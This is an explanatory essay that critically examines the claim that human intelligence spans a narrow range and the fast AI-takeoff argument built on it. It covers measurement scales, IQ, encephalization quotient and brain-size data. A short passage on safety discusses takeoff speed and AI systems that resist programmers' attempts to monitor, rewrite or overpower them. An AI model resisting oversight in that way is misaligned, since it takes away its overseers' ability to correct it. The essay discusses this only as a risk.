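# The Narrow Range of Human Intelligence and the Argument for Rapid AI Takeoff

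## The claim that the human range is narrow, and the takeoff argument built on it

The narrow-range claim is that differences in intelligence among humans are small compared with both the gap between humans and other apes and how far intelligence could rise above the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began making the claim in the 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the blogger Tim Urban later brought it to a far larger audience. Most of the interest in the claim comes from its use in predicting AI progress. If the human range is narrow, AI that reaches the bottom of it may soon pass the top and keep improving.

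The human range is the span from the least to the most able human on a stated task or measure. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

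### The 2008 essay

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the claim is his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, which opens with two diagrams. The first is a horizontal line with "village idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right. He thinks intelligence looks this way in everyday life because people deal socially only with other people. His replacement diagram puts the mouse, the chimp, the "village idiot" and "Einstein" all near the left of a line that continues to the right.

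Neither line has units, a zero, or a rule for converting a brain or a test score into a position, so Yudkowsky spaced the labels by judgement rather than from measurements.

His reason for the spacing is anatomical. Einstein and the "village idiot" both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and whatever genetic differences separate them are minor, like adjustments to an engine. He calls the "brain-design-distance" between them tiny and takes the distance between the "village idiot" and a chimpanzee to be vastly larger. The essay gives almost no support for the second claim. Chimpanzees also have all three structures, so although the list of shared parts shows that humans have a common brain design, it doesn't show that the chimpanzee's design is remote from it.

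He also remarks that a chimp couldn't tell Einstein from the "village idiot". This is weak evidence that the two are close in intelligence, because someone who has never learned chess can't tell a club player from a grandmaster either, even though the grandmaster is far stronger.

At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right" of the replacement line. Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, writes that he was speechless. He put the disagreement down to a "cultural gap". At twelve, he had read science fiction about a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and for him that was what belonged on the right. He adds a third diagram, based on the researcher Carl Shulman's observation about how some academics seem to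 picture the scale. It spaces mouse, chimp, "village idiot", average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein evenly in that order, which puts Einstein ahead of the transhuman.

Yudkowsky admits that arguing from novels is a fallacy. A larger problem is that his reply may well miss what Hofstadter meant. Yudkowsky doesn't record Hofstadter's reasons, but the remark was about where Einstein stands. Putting a planet-sized computer at the far right makes the point that Einstein is not an upper limit, but it leaves open whether the "village idiot" is closer to Einstein or to the chimp. And if the line is long enough, the mouse and Einstein nearly coincide too, so the line no longer shows that humans are especially close to one another.

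### Self-improvement and the "AI arrow"

Yudkowsky (2006) had used the same two labels earlier, in a draft book chapter on AI and global risk, where he wrote that the entire range between them fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. He complained that people who hear the word "intelligence" think of Einstein rather than of humans as a species, and so they picture advanced AI as a bookish specialist. They forget that intelligence gave humans their advantage over lions and wolves. He likened Spearman's g, the common factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on different mental tests, to differences of a millimetre in height among giants. These points concern how powerful AI could be and don't address how quickly it would become that powerful.

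Yudkowsky turns to speed later in the same work, published as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He gives several reasons why AI might make a sudden leap, chiefly self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than humans can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the phrase similarly in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for a rapid increase in capabilities once AI systems can themselves design and build more capable ones.

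Whether a loop like this runs away depends on how much each improvement yields. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission, is above one, and dies out if k is below one. The team added uranium and graphite slowly and steadily, and with the 57th layer the pile could pass that threshold. At k = 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. A neutron lived about a tenth of a second on average, so two minutes held about 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly two. The average was that long only because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late. Yudkowsky notes that if the reaction had not depended on these delayed neutrons, the same k would have doubled the intensity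 every tenth of a second.

By analogy, AI self-improvement fizzles if each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements but not if each triggers 1.0006, and the builders may have done nothing dramatic in between. The analogy illustrates well how a threshold works, but it doesn't show where the threshold for AI lies, or whether k would stay above one once the easy improvements have gone. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, listed the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" among the open questions. The length of a generation also matters for AI, as it did for the pile. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability approaches infinity at a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each round of improvement takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

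Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a leap. He argued that human ancestors were under roughly steady selection pressure for millions of years, and then their intelligence became much more effective within a few tens of thousands of years. A promising AI prototype might also attract enough money to buy a thousand times more computing power, though he doubted that this would make the AI anywhere near a thousand times more intelligent.

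The narrow-range claim comes last on Yudkowsky's list. He argues that people see everything below the least able human as dumb. He imagines an "AI arrow" that creeps up the scale past mice and chimpanzees while everyone still calls AI dumb because it can't hold a fluent conversation or write a science paper. The arrow then crosses the whole human range in about a month. He describes this as an *apparently* sharp jump, but adds that he doesn't find the exact scenario plausible, mostly because he doesn't expect self-improving AI to advance at a slow, steady rate.

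That caveat deserves more attention than it usually gets. With self-improvement, AI progress speeds up. In the arrow story, the pace stays constant, and onlookers are surprised because they misjudged how far AI had to go. Either could happen without the other. A strong enough feedback loop would carry AI quickly across even a wide human range, and AI that improved at a constant rate would cross a narrow range quickly without any feedback. The narrow-range claim is directly relevant only to the arrow story.

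### Bostrom's figure and Urban's drawings

Bostrom reuses Yudkowsky's comparison in *Superintelligence*, in a figure titled "A less anthropomorphic scale?". The caption repeats that a dull person and a clever one may seem far apart yet have nearly indistinguishable minds. It also compares building times, which the lines in the 2008 essay did not. Bostrom thinks it will almost certainly be harder and take longer to build a machine with the general ability of a "village idiot" than to improve that machine until it is much smarter than any human. The figure appears in his chapter on the speed of takeoff, where he also proposes an equation for the rate of improvement.

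Bostrom's caption is a forecast about AI, which the essay's diagrams were not. It is weaker than it looks because it only compares the time needed to reach the human range with the time needed to go far beyond it. If engineers needed seventy years to reach the bottom of the range and thirty more to go far past the top, the caption would be correct, but the takeoff would still be slow by the definitions in Bostrom's book.

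Urban published two long posts on his site *Wait But Why* in January 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* did not endorse everything in them but recommended them as an accessible introduction, largely a layperson's attempt to summarize Bostrom's book. Urban added a time axis, drawing intelligence as a steepening curve that rises past animals and then quickly through the thin strip between a dumb human and Einstein. Another drawing shows a staircase on which humans stand a little above the chimpanzee, with many more steps overhead. He also described a scenario, which he said serious thinkers considered possible, in which an AI with a four-year-old's grasp of the world unifies the theories of physics within an hour and becomes superintelligent ninety minutes later. Many readers take these drawings to be the argument itself, and they contain much more about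 speed than Yudkowsky's line did.

The takeoff argument depends heavily on how levels of intelligence are spaced. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), a set of questions and answers for newcomers, explains slow takeoff with an invented scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the "village idiot" 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. It includes a warning in capital letters that IQ doesn't actually work this way. On this scale the human range is 140 points wide, and rats are only 50 points below the bottom of it. AI that gained points at a constant rate would take nearly three times as long to cross the human range as it had taken to get there from rat level. With Yudkowsky's spacing, the same AI gaining points at the same rate would cross the human range very quickly.

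Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Urban made different claims. Yudkowsky's essay is about how narrow the human range is and how large the space above it is. In his chapter, he raised the idea of AI crossing the human range in a month, then disowned that exact version while still calling large jumps probable. Bostrom claimed that AI would take less time to cross the range than to reach it, and Urban drew the crossing as nearly vertical. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff on other grounds, and later in 2008 he specified that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In 2025 he conceded that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to cross the human range, though he did not think this changed how vast the space above it is.

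### Why the length of the crossing matters for safety

A short crossing of the human range would leave people less warning and less time to correct mistakes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which sets out a long-running dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, draws the contrast with a slow takeoff most plainly. If progress is gradual, the danger becomes obvious before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test how AI slightly below human level behaves, governments have time to get involved, and nobody has to get everything right in advance.

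If AI crossed the human range in weeks, engineers would lose most of their chance to learn from AI slightly below human level, because it would be obsolete before they had finished their first round of tests. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky concluded that the methods for making AI safe have to exist before the AI does, because the groundwork takes years. He also concluded that those methods can't rely on programmers being able to monitor, rewrite or overpower a system that resists.

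The narrow-range claim also implies that people may get little warning. If they dismiss everything below human level as dumb, they will wait for a sign such as fluent speech or a publishable paper. On Yudkowsky's spacing, AI will have covered nearly all of the distance to the top of the human range by the time that sign appears.

Yudkowsky openly said that he assumed large jumps partly because that was the conservative assumption. He wrote that if the opposite assumption had been the conservative one, he would have demanded plans that could survive AI staying near human level for years, and he declined to give narrow confidence intervals on the question. This is a reasonable way to plan, but it isn't evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly.

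### The argument in steps

None of these authors wrote the takeoff argument out as a list of premises, and the popular versions run several of them together. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

1. Human brains are nearly alike, compared with the difference between human brains and those of other apes.
2. Humans therefore occupy a narrow band of possible intelligence.
3. Much room lies above that band.
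4. The effort or time that it takes to improve AI tracks distance on this scale.

*Conclusion:* AI will cross the human band fast, and will not stop there.

Premise 1 is a biological claim. Besides the shared anatomy, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary argument for it in his 2006 draft. He argued that in a species that reproduces sexually, complex machinery with many interdependent parts has to be nearly universal, because an individual who inherits only some of the parts gets little benefit from them. If so, people can differ in how their cognitive machinery is tuned but hardly in its basic design.

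The inference in Premise 2 from brain structure to intelligence needs support, because small changes to a complicated device sometimes have small effects and sometimes large ones.

Premise 3 is probably the least controversial, but it doesn't affect how fast AI crosses the human range. The crossing takes the same time whether the space above it is huge or tiny. That space matters for the second half of the conclusion, that AI keeps going, which also requires that there be no special obstacle at or just above the level of the best humans.

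Premise 4 is that AI will cross the human range quickly because the range is narrow. Someone can accept premises 1 to 3 and still expect AI to spend thirty years inside that range. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't contain premise 4, but Bostrom comes close to asserting it in his caption, and Urban assumes it in his time axis. *The range of human intelligence*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says that arguments about the narrow range only "sometimes" go further and claim that crossing it will take little development effort, so progress around human level will seem very fast.

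### Three meanings of "small gap"

The argument seems smoother than it is because "the gap is small" can mean three things.

The claim that the human range is narrow can be about design, performance, or time. As a claim about design, it means that few changes would turn a less able person's brain into a more able person's. As a claim about performance, it means that the two brains can do nearly the same things, nearly as well. As a claim about time, it means that once engineers have a machine equal to the less able person, they will soon have one equal to the more able person. The takeoff conclusion is about time, but the essay argues mainly about design.

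In ordinary engineering, two designs can be almost identical and still perform very differently. A single wrong character, for example, can stop a large program from running at all. Fixing it may take a minute or a month, depending on how hard the error is to find, so a programmer can infer very little about the repair time from how similar the broken and working versions are.

A reader, Anna Salamon, made a similar point in the comments on the essay in 2008. She distinguished the effort it takes to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. She thought the chimp–human gap was obviously immense compared with the differences among humans when measured by design effort, but less obviously so when measured by accomplishments such as technological innovation. Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales and that the case was less clear for accomplishment, but he doubted that the two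 would diverge as much as his commenters supposed. He said he wanted to discuss the generator of the accomplishments. This is a fair clarification of what he meant, and it places his diagram on the scale of design effort.

The argument can get from design to time only if AI developers are following something like the path from chimpanzee to human, in steps of roughly the same relative size. Yudkowsky's other views make this hard to assume. In the 2006 draft he described the space of possible minds as a huge map on which all humans occupy one tiny circle, and he said that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. If that is right, it supports premise 3 but undercuts premise 4, because the few changes that separate one human brain from another are changes to a *human* brain. A machine with a different architecture might match the less able of two people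 and need a wholly different set of changes, many or few, to match the more able one.

AI Impacts reaches a compatible conclusion through a different argument. It accepts that human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, and that this might suggest a small engineering effort. But it argues that people would differ noticeably in ability whether or not brains were difficult to improve, so we can't infer much about how fast AI will advance from either the similarity of human brains or the spread in human performance.

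The time reading also requires a moment when AI enters the human range and a moment when it leaves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence fits on a single line. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes to mix striking insight with surprising errors within one domain. Such an AI would enter and leave the human range separately on each task, and the dates may be decades apart from one task to the next.

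## What it means to say that one gap in intelligence is larger than another

The narrow-range claim is about the sizes of gaps in intelligence. Nearly everyone agrees that Einstein was more intelligent than a dull person and that both were more intelligent than any chimpanzee, but this only ranks the three. Calling one gap smaller than another requires a scale on which distances can be compared, and Yudkowsky's line has no such scale.

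### Ranks, intervals and ratios

A marathon yields three kinds of numbers. Finishing places show who beat whom, but not by how much. The runner in second place may be a second or an hour behind the winner. Arrival times also let us compare the gaps between runners. If the first three finish at 12:10, 12:11 and 12:31, the second gap is twenty times as long as the first. But the time of day alone can't show that one runner took twice as long as another, because it isn't measured from the start of the race. We need each runner's elapsed time to make that comparison.

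The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called scales of these kinds ordinal, interval and ratio. He distinguished them by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. Suppose the chimp, the "village idiot" and Einstein are labelled 1, 2 and 3. Changing the labels to 1, 2 and 100 makes the human range 98 times as wide as the gap between the chimp and the village idiot, while changing them to 1, 99 and 100 makes that gap 98 times as wide as the human range.

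An interval scale allows only two changes to its numbers, multiplying them all by the same positive amount and adding the same constant to each, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Neither change affects which of two gaps is larger, because the constant cancels out in subtraction and the multiplier scales every gap equally. The narrow-range claim therefore needs at least an interval scale. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object at 60°C, which isn't twice as hot as one at 30°C because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, it is only about 10% hotter.

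Equal intervals are hard to establish even for temperature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the physicist Ernst Mach noticed in the 1890s that different thermometer fluids expand at different rates, so two intervals that are equal when measured with one fluid are unequal when measured with another. He concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people chose a standard. Physical theory at least tied temperature to the motion of particles, but there is no comparable theory of intelligence.

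Some statisticians think Stevens's categories do more harm than good. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to software designers using them as a guide because they say it ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens conceded that psychologists often get useful results by averaging data that are strictly only ranks. This leniency is reasonable for data that someone has collected and can check against other data, but it doesn't help with a line on which the author placed the labels by eye.

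### Why IQ doesn't extend to chimpanzees

IQ may not provide the missing scale, because it ranks people against one another. Test designers give the same questions to a large sample, rank the results, and convert the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread in a population) of 15 points. Someone who outscores half the sample gets 100, someone who outscores 84% gets 115, and someone who outscores 98% gets about 130. In Cato Unbound's *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007), the intelligence researcher James Flynn contrasts scores of this kind with a ruler, which has a zero point.

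Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, warns that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. He adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, but on an interval scale those two rises would be equal. Stevens's description fits better, since he thought intelligence tests were ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones.

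IQ scores can't show whether the range of human intelligence is narrow or wide, because the conversion to a bell curve fixes their spread in advance. If everyone's ability moved halfway towards the average, the test designers would rank a new sample, apply the same conversion, and get a standard deviation of 15 points again.

The IQ scale also can't show how far a chimpanzee falls below humans. If all eight billion people took the test, the lowest scorer's rank would convert to an IQ of about 5. A chimpanzee ranked just below that person would also get about 5, and so would a mouse in the same position, because the conversion uses only rank and ignores how far behind the last human they are.

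Haier wants a ratio scale of intelligence and says none exists yet. He discusses a proposal by the psychologist Arthur Jensen to time people's responses on simple, standardized mental tasks. Milliseconds have a true zero and equal units, and experimenters could time an ape or a computer in the same way. But the scale would measure speed, and a pocket calculator that answers a thousand times faster than a mathematician isn't a thousand times more intelligent.

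### Mouse, chimpanzee and human on one measure

Biologists comparing the intelligence of species often start with the brain, because they can weigh it. Brain weight as a share of body weight gives odd results. According to *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, the brain makes up 10% of a shrew's weight and less than 2% of a man's. The encephalization quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison developed in the late 1960s, is an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its body weight. The rationale, according to *Whatever you want*, is that larger bodies need larger brains to run them, and any brain left over is available for intelligence. In Jerison's formula for mammals, the expected brain weight in grams is 0.12 times the body weight in grams raised to the power of two-thirds. For a 65 kg person this gives about 194 g, so a 1,350 g brain has an EQ of about 7.

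In the Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander tried to use EQ to check Yudkowsky's picture. He gave mice an EQ of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5, but admitted he didn't know whether to divide these numbers or subtract them.

| Gap | By ratio | By subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 2.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| Chimpanzee to human | 7.5 ÷ 2.5 = 3 | 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 |

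The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human if we compare ratios (5 against 3), but smaller if we compare differences (2 against 5). Comparing differences in logarithms gives the same ranking as comparing ratios, because subtracting the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their ratio.

*Measurement and Measurement Theory* states that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale. The two EQ calculations disagree for a slightly different reason. Both are legitimate, because EQ has a true zero, but "gap" can mean either a difference or a ratio. For example, Alexander writes that a bacterium and an elephant differ less in absolute size than two subspecies of blue whale do. By ratio, though, the elephant is more than a billion billion times heavier than the bacterium, while the two whales weigh nearly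 the same.

Whether to compare gaps in EQ by ratio or by difference depends on the purpose of the comparison. Ratios would show how many generations evolution needed to cross each gap if every doubling of EQ took about the same number, while differences would show this if every added unit did. Alexander's figures don't establish which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither ratios nor differences would show how long an engineer would need to make the equivalent step with a computer.

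### How well brain size predicts ability

EQ would also have to track ability, and among primates it does so poorly. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports that Deaner and colleagues (2007) found overall brain size to be a better predictor of cognitive ability in non-human primates than EQ, though it also cites two opposing studies, by Amici and colleagues and by Schmitt and colleagues. A later review, *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, finds that the best predictors across primate studies are consistently absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio, which compares the brain's outer layer with the rest of it.

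Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas but less ability, a mismatch that *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites as evidence against EQ. It also gives the human EQ as seven relative to other mammals but three relative to other primates, so the figure depends on which animals humans are compared with. *Why big brains?* notes that a species' EQ may also reflect a recent change in its body size. By Jerison's formula, a species that doubled its body weight and kept the same brain would lose 37% of its EQ without becoming any less intelligent.

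Absolute brain size has the opposite weakness. It works fairly well within the primates but ranks elephants and whales above humans. Even if brain size predicts test performance very well, a species with twice the brain doesn't necessarily have twice the ability. Deaner's result therefore helps with the order of species much more than with the distances between them.

### Alexander's "Zoological IQ"

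EQ gives the human species one number, so it can't compare the range among humans with the gap between humans and other animals, as the narrow-range claim does. To make that comparison, Alexander imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the "village idiot" 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. The numbers resemble the invented scale in *What is superintelligence?*, but here he offered them as a serious hypothesis about how intelligence might be spaced.

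On this scale, the "village idiot" is 30 points above the chimpanzee and 150 points below Einstein. The human range is therefore five times as wide as the gap below it, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture. If an AI project reached chimpanzee level in five years and kept gaining four points a year, it would take another seven and a half years to reach the bottom of the human range and thirty-seven and a half more to reach the top. The human range is also wider when measured by ratios instead of differences, but by much less, since going from 50 to 200 takes two doublings and going from 20 to 50 takes about 1.3.

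Nobody measured any of these scores. Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but he changed his mind because chess programs had taken decades to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. He chose a spacing that would explain this, and his main objection to it was a feeling that it couldn't possibly be true. This is a fair way to form a hypothesis, but because he based the scale on the history of AI, it can't serve as independent evidence about how fast AI will improve.

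### Scales meant for every possible mind

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the best-known attempt at a scale for all minds in 2007. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to systems very unlike humans, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) puts it. Their measure, universal intelligence, is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

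Here π is the agent, which might be a person, an animal or a program. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that gives out rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can simulate μ. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward added up across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

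This measure gives every mind a score, so the gap between two minds is in principle the difference between their scores. But nobody can calculate the scores, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change that length by up to some fixed number of bits, and a change of 100 bits changes a task's weight by a factor of about 10^30. Two agents with different strengths can therefore swap ranks when the language changes. Also, no agent can score above 1, so a superintelligence that could do vastly more than Einstein might score only slightly higher than him.

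José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, has tried to turn these definitions into tests that people, animals and machines could all take. In 2010, he and David Dowe proposed one that replaces K with a quantity that a computer can calculate. The test adjusts its difficulty to the test-taker, and the examiner can stop at any point and still have an estimate. His group tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns from rewards, and the algorithm did about as well as the people. Q-learning can't hold a conversation or make travel plans, so the most likely explanation is that the test left out most of what people use their intelligence for.

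AI Impacts instead measures distance by how difficult it is to build a machine with a given level of intelligence. It offers no formal unit and aims only at rough comparisons, for instance between the human range and the distance from a mouse to a human, or from a rock to a mouse. This is the most relevant measure for forecasting takeoff. If distance means building effort, a narrow human range is by definition one that takes little effort to cross, and premise 4 of the takeoff argument, that effort tracks distance, becomes trivially true. But then the similarity of human brains no longer establishes that the range is narrow. That would require a separate argument that engineers can get from one end to the other with little effort.

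Effort isn't the same as time, either. If AI companies increase their spending tenfold, they may cover the same distance in far fewer years.

### Whether intelligence has a single dimension

All of these scales reduce a mind to one number, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no principled way to do this. They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, in which intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and is more general when it covers more goals and environments. But to get a single number, someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the scores. They write that one model built this way might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model would give it a very different number. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, which is one of many possible choices.

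The task list is also easy to bias. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and a dolphin's list might rank people low. In a talk summarized in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to think that anyone can characterize intelligence "purely", without considering the limitations, strategies and goals of a particular kind of agent. She also called it a fallacy to assume that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a person's.

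The argument about weights is a strong objection to comparing the sizes of gaps in intelligence, but a weaker objection to ranking minds. If one mind does better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. An adult human may come close to outperforming a mouse in this way, at least on tasks that call for reasoning. But the size of the human's lead still depends on the weights, and the narrow-range claim is about the sizes of such leads.

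Defenders of a single dimension of intelligence can point to the general factor, g. People who do well on one kind of demanding mental task tend to do well on others, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* says that g captures this pattern. This empirical finding is good support for speaking of a human range at all, because if people's abilities were unrelated, the "village idiot" and Einstein would not mark the ends of a single range.

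It gives much less support for extending the line to chimpanzees and machines. Psychologists calculate g from differences between people, so anything that everyone in the sample can do equally well, such as recognizing a face or following a sentence, contributes nothing to it. Yet such abilities might separate a person from a chimpanzee or a robot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that high IQ scores may accompany wider abilities in humans but not in anything else. They deny that language models' scores on such tests, which are already above the human average, show broad, humanlike ability.

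Evidence for a general factor in animals is more contested. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* uses two meta-analyses that each combine many experiments into one estimate of cognitive performance per primate genus. These estimates suggest that some genera do better than others across a range of tests. But species also differ in eyesight, dexterity and willingness to work for food, and any of these could raise or lower an animal's scores on many tests at once. According to *Whatever you want*, research on primate brain evolution usually produces inconsistent results. Even if a general factor were well established among primates, it might not be the dimension on which people differ.

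*Xeno-Interpretability* describes approaches that compare an AI with people on separate dimensions, such as planning, learning and scientific ability, even if the AI is radically non-human. This is a middle position between ranking all minds on a single scale and not comparing them at all. On this view, the human range could be narrow for one ability and wide for another.

### Which versions of the claim are testable

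The narrow-range claim can't currently be tested as a statement about intelligence in general, because its truth depends on which scale we choose, and no evidence settles that choice. Yudkowsky's diagram and Alexander's Zoological IQ put the same creatures in the same order, and no experiment described so far could show that either spaces them correctly.

The claim that one gap in intelligence is larger than another can be tested when the quantity being compared is specified. Biologists can compare the variation in brains and genes among people with the gap between people and chimpanzees, provided they say whether they are comparing differences or ratios. Psychologists can compare gaps in performance on a specific task that has its own unit, such as errors made, problems solved or chess rating. A narrow range on one task would not show that the range is narrow on another.

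The version of the claim closest to the takeoff argument is about crossing time, which is how long AI takes to go from weak human performance on a task to better than the best human. Testing it requires a fixed task, a weak and a strong human benchmark, and the dates on which machines passed each one, but not a measure of how far Einstein is from a chimpanzee.

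## How similar human brains are, and what follows for building smarter machines

The first premise of the takeoff argument is that human brains differ much less from one another than from the brains of other apes. Yudkowsky supported it with a list of parts that every human brain has. We can also check it against biologists' measurements of brain weight, neuron counts and whole genomes in humans and chimpanzees. The premise holds up very well for genes, fairly well for brain size, and much less clearly for the number of neurons.

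### Brain size

The average adult human brain weighs about 1,400 g and the average chimpanzee brain about 390 g, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024). Weights ranged from 900 to 1,720 g among 1,130 human adults and from 308 to 458 g among 42 captive chimpanzees. The human brains therefore differed by up to 820 g, while the lightest human brain was only 442 g heavier than the heaviest chimpanzee brain.

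On Slate Star Codex, Alexander made a similar rough comparison using a much smaller sample of 46 American men of European descent, whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cm³. He put chimpanzee brains at 275 to 500 cm³ and concluded that the largest and smallest human brains differ in size by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's.

| Sample | Smallest to largest human | Largest chimpanzee to smallest human |
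|---|---|---|
| Alexander's figures | 450 cm³ (1.4 times) | 550 cm³ (2.1 times) |
| Pittella's figures | 820 g (1.9 times) | 442 g (2.0 times) |

Alexander's "about the same" is a little generous by his own numbers, because it holds only for the largest chimpanzees and only if we compare sizes by subtracting. A chimpanzee in the middle of his range is about 660 cm³ below the smallest man. Pittella's figures support his claim better, but a sample of 1,130 people will include more unusual brains than samples of 46 people or 42 chimpanzees. Some of the human spread also has little to do with intelligence. Pittella attributes 9–12% of it to the difference between men and women and some of the rest to height, and notes that average brain weight falls by about a tenth in old age.

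The standard deviation is a fairer measure of spread because it doesn't grow with sample size. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used scans from a large British health study and excluded people with neurological disease. Across roughly 20,000 people aged 44 to 81, brain volume averaged 1,168 cm³, with a standard deviation of 111 cm³. About 95% of people would then fall between 946 and 1,390 cm³. An average chimpanzee brain is about 375 cm³, roughly seven standard deviations below the human average. This comparison is approximate because the human figures come from scans of older people, while the chimpanzee figure comes from weighed brains.

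There is a clear gap between chimpanzee and human brain sizes, but human brains also vary considerably in size. The range that covers 95% of people is more than half as wide as the difference between the chimpanzee and human averages.

### Neurons in the cortex

Brain volume is a crude measure of computing power, because some animals pack their neurons much more tightly than others. An African elephant has about 5.6 billion neurons in its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, that is fewer than the estimated 8 billion in a chimpanzee's cortex, even though the chimpanzee's brain is far smaller.

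Anatomists long counted neurons by examining small samples of tissue under a microscope and scaling up, a method called stereology. In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a faster method, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind the tissue in a detergent solution until the cells burst and only their nuclei remain, floating in the liquid. They stir the liquid until it is uniform, count the nuclei in a few tiny drops, and scale up to the total volume. A stain that sticks to the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells were neurons.

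In 2009, Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel, Lent and their colleagues used this method to arrive at the now familiar figure of 86 billion neurons for a whole human brain, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. They had only four brains. Critics have objected to the small sample and to the method, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure against them. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, later applied the method to the cortex of 43 people who had shown no cognitive decline. Pittella sets these two studies beside two others that used stereology, by Haug and by Pakkenberg and Gundersen:

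| Study | Brains | Method | Range (billions) | Average (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haug | 111 | Stereology | 10–25 | 16.5 |
| Pakkenberg and Gundersen | 94 | Stereology | 14.7–32 | 21 |
| Azevedo and colleagues | 4 | Isotropic fractionator | – | 16.3 |
| Castro-Fonseca and colleagues | 43 | Isotropic fractionator | 7.2–14.4 | 10.2 |

The averages for the number of neurons in the human cortex differ by a factor of two, partly because Castro-Fonseca and colleagues left out the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that an earlier study had covered. Pittella gives 7.4 billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees, based on one female. A person has between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many as that chimpanzee, depending on which human average we use.

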